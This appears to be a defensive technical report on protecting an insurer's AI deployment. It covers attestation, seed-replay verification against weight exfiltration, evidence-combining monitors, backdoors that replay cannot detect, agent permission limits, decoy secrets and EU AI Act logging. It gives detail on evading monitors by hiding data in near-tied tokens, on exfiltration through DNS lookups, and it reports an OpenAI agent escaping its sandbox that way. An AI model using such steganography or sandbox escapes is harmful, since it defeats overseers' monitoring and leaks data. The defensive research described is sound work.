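If the insurer rents a model from a cloud company, it can't inspect the server. Hardware attestation gives it some evidence about what is running there. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a computer described earlier, and the check has four steps:

1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software loaded into it.
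2. That software computes the digest of the model files before loading them.
3. The insurer sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a statement that covers this number, both digests and a public key for the connection, using a key that can be traced to the chip maker.
4. The insurer checks the signature, compares the digests with the ones it expects, and sends its data only over a connection secured with that public key.

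The random number stops the cloud company from reusing an old statement, and the connection key stops it from passing the data to a different machine. For a large model, the graphics cards must also support attestation, as some recent Nvidia cards do.

The insurer needs to know which digests to expect. If the cloud company keeps its software secret, a familiar digest shows only that the same software is running as before. The attestation statement describes what the machine loaded, so an intruder who exploits a bug in the running program may not change the digest. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to attack the hardware. If the expected model contains a backdoor, attestation still correctly confirms that this model is running.

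Attestation links a particular answer to the model only if the protected software also signs its answers. Inference verification provides evidence about individual answers without special hardware.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls an AI company's server and wants to steal the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The same check could reveal a server that leaks an insurer's data in this way or runs a different model from the declared one.

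The check relies on the fact that a computer's random choices are not really random. The software starts from a number called the seed and calculates the rest from it. In one common method, the Gumbel-max trick, the seed and the position in the text determine a number g_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

z_i / T + g_i

where z_i is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. The numbers g_i come from a distribution that gives each token its usual probability. Anyone who has the model, the input, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

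Suppose a letter begins "Your claim has been". With invented numbers, the calculation for three possible next words is:

| Token | Model's score divided by temperature | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "accepted" | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| "received" | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

If the next word should be "accepted" but the log contains "approved", something may have interfered with the choice, even though "approved" also reads naturally.

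A trusted server, the verifier, makes this comparison for a random sample of logged answers. The selection must stay secret, or the intruder would hide data only in answers that won't be checked. The verifier runs the logged input and output through the model together, which gives the scores at every position at once. It doesn't generate the answer again, because one different word would change the rest of the text. For short texts, this method uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating them.

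Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because of the rounding differences described earlier, when two totals are almost equal. If Δ is the gap between the expected token's total and the logged token's, and rounding typically shifts each total by σ, the chance that rounding put the logged token ahead of the expected one is

Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1, a gap of 0.01 gives a chance of 47%, so the mismatch means little. The gap of 0.6 in the example gives about one in 90,000.

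Rinberg and colleagues call a token safe if this chance is above a chosen threshold. A token below the threshold is suspicious if it is still among the model's highest-scoring choices, and dangerous otherwise. They then calculate how much data an intruder could hide without being flagged. A position can carry no hidden data if the verifier would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two, whatever encoding the intruder uses.

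The evaluation covered four models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the hidden capacity fell below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, by which time the model might be out of date. An intruder who chooses unusual prompts could find more positions with several acceptable tokens, so the hidden capacity may be higher under attack.

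The false-positive rate is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 1% but the list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to single tokens, 3% of honest 300-token answers would contain a false alarm at 0.01%, and 95% would at 1%. A company could not investigate that many answers, so it needs a way to combine weak evidence.

Other methods of inference verification have larger drawbacks. Zero-knowledge proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Some methods that need less computation compare fingerprints of the model's internal activations, but a dishonest operator can return any text and then compute matching fingerprints for it.

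### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a way to combine the evidence in October 2026. For each answer, their monitor records whether any mismatch occurred where the gap between the two leading totals was larger than a set size. Let A be 1 if so and 0 if not, and let q be a cautious estimate of how often this happens on an honest server. The evidence starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

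1 + λ(A − q)

λ depends only on earlier answers and grows if they had more mismatches than expected. If q is 0.1 and λ is at its upper limit of 5, an answer with a large mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. The evidence soon grows on a tampered server because large mismatches are more common there.

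The monitor does this for seven gap sizes and raises an alarm when the average evidence reaches 200. An honest server then has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, hardware and software stay similar to those in the trusted period used to estimate q.

The researchers tested the monitor against two kinds of intruder on four models. One kind could not see the seed and so could not tell which token choices would look suspicious. The monitor caught this intruder in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on honest answers. But a server normally has access to its own seed, and hiding it requires a special design, such as a separate machine that picks the tokens.

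The other intruder knew the seed and hid data only where two tokens were nearly tied. This was much harder to detect:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Tests with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor never detected this intruder on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the earlier headline result. That is consistent with the earlier limit of 0.5%, because an unchecked server could send about 17 bits per token with this model's vocabulary, and 0.030 bits is about 0.2% of that.

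At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200, or 15 answers of the average length in the test. Replay is therefore a good defence against the theft of a large model but a poor one against the theft of a key or password.

These percentages are less certain than they look because the 1,000 sequences behind them were drawn repeatedly from the same 250 answers. The test servers also processed one request at a time, whereas busy servers process many together. Rinberg and colleagues name this batching as the most common source of rounding differences, so intruders might find it easier to hide on busy servers. However, the tested code could be read only with token probabilities, which several large providers don't give their customers.

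### A tampered server and a backdoored model

Replay checks whether an answer is what the approved model should have produced. It won't detect a backdoor in the approved model itself, because the verifier runs the same weights on the same triggered input with the same seed, gets the same payload and reports a match. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote that excludes attacks in which a model reveals its weights as "intended behavior".

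| What someone has changed | Replay with the approved model | Replay with a clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| The software that picks tokens on the server | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The weights on the server, after approval | Mismatch, at least when the payload appears | Mismatch, at least when the payload appears |
| The weights, before approval | Match | Mismatch when the payload appears |
| The chat template, before approval | Match | Mismatch when the payload appears, if the verifier uses the original template |

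The same applies to covert channels. Replay may reveal that someone has tampered with the server to hide a password in its choice of words, but it won't reveal a model trained to do this, as in the TrojanStego experiments, because every token will match.

The log is still useful in this case, because each use of the backdoor adds a triggered input to it. If the insurer later obtains a clean reference model, it can run a two-model test on the logged inputs, though the leak or wrong payment will already have happened.

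### Limiting what an agent can do

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. Zeng and colleagues, who planted backdoors by editing a few neurons, point out that the harm depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit. They advise users to give an agent access to credentials and sensitive files only when it needs them, to log its commands, file changes and network calls, and to require approval for consequential actions.

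The insurer's agent reads letters and updates claims records, so it needs neither a shell nor access to the web. It could still change a payment record, so a clerk should approve any payment above a certain amount. The clerk needs to see the tool call and the claimant's letter, because the agent's summary may leave out what it did. Approval works best for rare, important actions, because someone who approves hundreds of commands a day will probably stop reading them.

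Experiments by Haryati and Zychlinski provide some evidence for these limits. No secret could leak in the runs where the agent's environment held none, so they recommend giving an agent short-lived credentials only when it needs them, instead of leaving permanent ones in its environment.

They also tested network restrictions. When a gateway blocked everything except name lookups, the secret got out in five of six tool formats. They then set the gateway to answer lookups only for approved names. The model issued its command as before, but the gateway refused to forward any lookup that contained part of the secret. Lookups for approved names still worked.

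The test covered only one model and one malicious command, but the weakness it addresses is common. Haryati and Zychlinski cite researchers who used name lookups to get data out of the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, and out of an Amazon sandbox advertised as having no external network access. OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models after one of its own agents got out the same way. It then blocked the route at two separate points and allowed lookups only for approved names.

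A list of approved services doesn't stop leaks through those services. If the agent is allowed to upload files to a code-sharing site, an attacker with an account there could receive them.

The harness can also check each tool call before executing it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a test in which such a monitor caught every malicious call by the SilentCall agents, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%. If that rate applied to the insurer, 10,000 legitimate calls a day would produce 173 false alarms. The monitor might also miss a payload that resembles the agent's normal work.

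None of these limits helps much when the payload is an ordinary output. A coding assistant can write insecure programs without unusual permissions, and a model can hide a password in a letter without them too. The best protection against leaking passwords this way is to keep them out of the model's input.

### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret is a fake password or key that the insurer places where a thief would find it. It can reveal a leak in two ways.

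A defender can plant a fake secret and search outgoing traffic for it. Haryati and Zychlinski generated a new fake secret after training their model, put it only in the sandbox, and recovered it from the gateway's log of name lookups. The command that sent the secret had encoded it, so a search for the plain text would have missed it. A defender therefore has to search for common encodings too, but an attacker can avoid the search by encrypting the data.

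The other is to watch for anyone using the decoy. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with a fake password, so a single attempt is strong evidence of a leak. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend this but did not test it. It should work however the password got out, even if it was hidden in the wording of a letter. But it detects a theft only afterwards, and only if the thief tries the decoy. A backdoor that targets one particular secret might never take the decoy.

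These records are useful only if someone acts on them. The gateway refused the malicious lookups and logged the names containing the secret, while the agent finished its task. Haryati and Zychlinski write that "recording is not detecting". Long, random-looking names or sudden bursts of lookups could trigger automatic alarms.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance also count as high-risk, but a model that only sorts claims letters probably does not.

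*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results.

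Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These organisations must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

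None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared, and it covers quality management.

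A log could satisfy these articles and still be of little use in finding a backdoor. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping* page notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention model digests, sampling seeds, tool calls or network requests, and nobody can replay an answer without the seed and the full input. The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the insurer keeps logs for only six months and discovers a leak after a year, it will already have deleted the input that triggered the leak.
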